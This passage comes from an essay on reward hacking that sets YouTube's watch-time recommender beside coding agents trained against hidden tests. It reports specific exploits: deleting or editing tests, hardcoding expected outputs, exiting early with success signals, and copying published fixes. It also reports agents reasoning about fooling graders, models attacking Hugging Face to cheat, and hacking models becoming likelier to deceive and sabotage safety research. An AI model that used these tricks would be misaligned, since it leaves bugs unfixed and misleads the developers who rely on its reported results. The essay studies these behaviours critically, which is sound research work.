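The gap between the measure and the aim is even clearer in programming. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how developers commonly train models to repair software. They take a public project as it was before somebody fixed a bug, give the model a description of the bug, and let it edit the code. They then base the reward on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The developers want a correct repair, and they use passing the tests as a proxy for it.

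A model can pass the tests without repairing anything. It may delete or alter the tests, or end the program early with a signal that everything succeeded. It may also write code that works only for the test cases. For example, if a program should add two numbers and the tests check only that 2 and 3 make 5, a model can write code that always returns 5.

Agents can also game a task by finding the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on its language model of that name, describes agents that downloaded a published fix and used it to build their own. This earned the reward without showing that the agents could work out the fix from the bug report. After noticing a tendency towards such behaviour in early experiments, the developers added training examples to discourage it, removed leaked solutions from the training environments, and restricted network access. They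 also built a "hack agent" to search each environment for remaining weaknesses, fixed what it found, and ran it again.

The developers in this case designed the objective, saw the result and tried to stop it, so there is little doubt about their aim. In its report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic (2025) likewise counts code written only to pass tests as reward hacking.

Researchers can also check whether training causes the behaviour, which nobody outside YouTube could do for watch time. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four gamed their specifications more often after the training, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on other tasks. Some of the coding problems included one test that expected a wrong answer. No correct program could pass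 that test, so a program that passed every test was written to satisfy the tests rather than solve the problem. The comparison is flawed because some of the models struggled with the more complicated tasks before the training and so had fewer chances to cheat.

Even here, the verdict can depend on whose aims count. Looking up a published fix is usually sensible for a programmer, and a customer who only wants working software may be happy with the result. Xiaomi's developers counted looking up the fix as a failure because they wanted to train a model to find fixes itself. Deleting the tests is harder to excuse because it leaves everyone with the original bug.

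### Whether stronger optimizers do worse

The last claim in the table matters most to people who worry about catastrophe, but the YouTube case gives it little support. The 2016 ranking network did not plan and had no model of the engineers who checked its work. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, calls the risks of such systems "not speculative" and points to YouTube and Facebook, but acknowledges that these sites largely relied on static machine learning. To show that stronger optimizers do worse, a critic would at least want to know whether the recommender promoted more extreme videos as it improved between 2012 and 2018. YouTube might be able to tell from its own logs, but outside researchers have no systematic record of its recommendations for most of that period.

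The claim therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on YouTube, and the best one starts from the limits of any proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models a simple recommender in which the total value to the designers first rises and then falls as optimization proceeds, whichever of their aims the proxy leaves out. A weak optimizer may stop while the proxy is still helping, but a stronger one continues past that point. The designers may have adopted the proxy because it worked well at the start.

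Greater capability may also let a system hide its behavior. YouTube's engineers could detect clickbait because disappointed viewers left within seconds, and the recommender could not conceal this. Rogero reports that some recent AI agents explicitly reason about how to fool the software that grades them. In one benchmark, 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included a written justification, which suggests that the models often treat an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. If an agent also learned which exploits its overseers would notice, the overseers would see fewer failures and have fewer chances to fix them.

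The best objection is that a stronger optimizer may also be better at what its designers want. YouTube's tabloid videos raised watch time for a few weeks and then lowered it, so a system better at maximising viewing over several months would have recommended fewer of them. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a similar effect in a simulation. People who blindly followed the recommender's suggestions would end up at extreme content, but most simulated users had little interest in it and rarely chose it, so the recommender could learn to show it less. The model is simpler than YouTube's system, and a recommender that learned this way could still keep showing extreme videos to the few people who wanted them.

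More capable language models might likewise understand their instructions better and take fewer shortcuts, but the evidence is mixed. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, reported in 2026 that newer models hacked their rewards far more often than older ones, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On one set of problems, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91 to 82 percent when Cursor made the test conditions stricter. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but it also admitted that its own model had the largest drop on another set, which makes the report more credible.

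Rogero writes that more capable models generally cheated more often on one benchmark, ImpossibleBench, with Claude models as the exception, but less often on another, SpecBench. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems at 37.5 percent, compared with 45 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

Asking a model not to cheat has also had mixed results. Rogero cites a 2025 test by METR, an independent evaluator, in which a model hacked its reward in 80 percent of attempts, and in 95 percent when the prompt told it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. *Reward Hacking* reports that a year later, an instruction against hacking cut Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5 to 20 percent. The tasks differed, so the figures don't measure progress, but they show that a model can keep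 cheating after being told what the designer wants, and that an instruction can reduce cheating in a newer model.

But how often a system games its objective is a separate question from how much harm it does when it succeeds. The early exploits were things like a simulated boat going in circles. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Anthropic has also found that models that learned to hack rewards became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. So there is fairly good evidence that more capable systems can do worse things when they pursue a bad target, but not that they always game their objectives more often. The YouTube case adds almost no evidence on either point, because its recommender could not break into another company's computers or reason about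 how to fool its engineers.

### What YouTube still adds

YouTube's advantage over these cases is that its objective influenced ordinary people for years. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* says that over 70 percent of YouTube views come from recommendations, and WIRED puts recommended viewing at 700 million hours a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the flattering model appeared, so that failure could also have reached many people, but it lasted less than a week. YouTube ranked its videos largely by watch time for several years, long enough for video makers to learn what the recommender promoted and build careers on it.

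The length of time a recommender influences its viewers could limit how much a later fix can repair. Developers who find a coding agent cheating can retrain it and rerun the tests, and when OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, new conversations returned to normal. When YouTube began to demote borderline videos in 2019, it could change what people would see next, but it couldn't undo any effect that years of viewing had already had on their political beliefs.

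The YouTube case is also useful because its designers' aims were muddled, as those of other companies that deploy AI to the public are likely to be. Laboratory tests with a clear right answer leave that problem out. Researchers who train a coding agent, for example, usually know what a correct fix looks like.

The features that make YouTube more realistic also make it harder to learn from. Researchers can train a coding model with and without a reward and compare the results, but they can't rerun YouTube from 2012 to 2019 with a different objective. In his testimony, Russell asked for regulation to give researchers access to the platforms. Access to YouTube's old experiments would be especially valuable because those experiments compared different rankings on real viewers while YouTube was still making the disputed recommendations.
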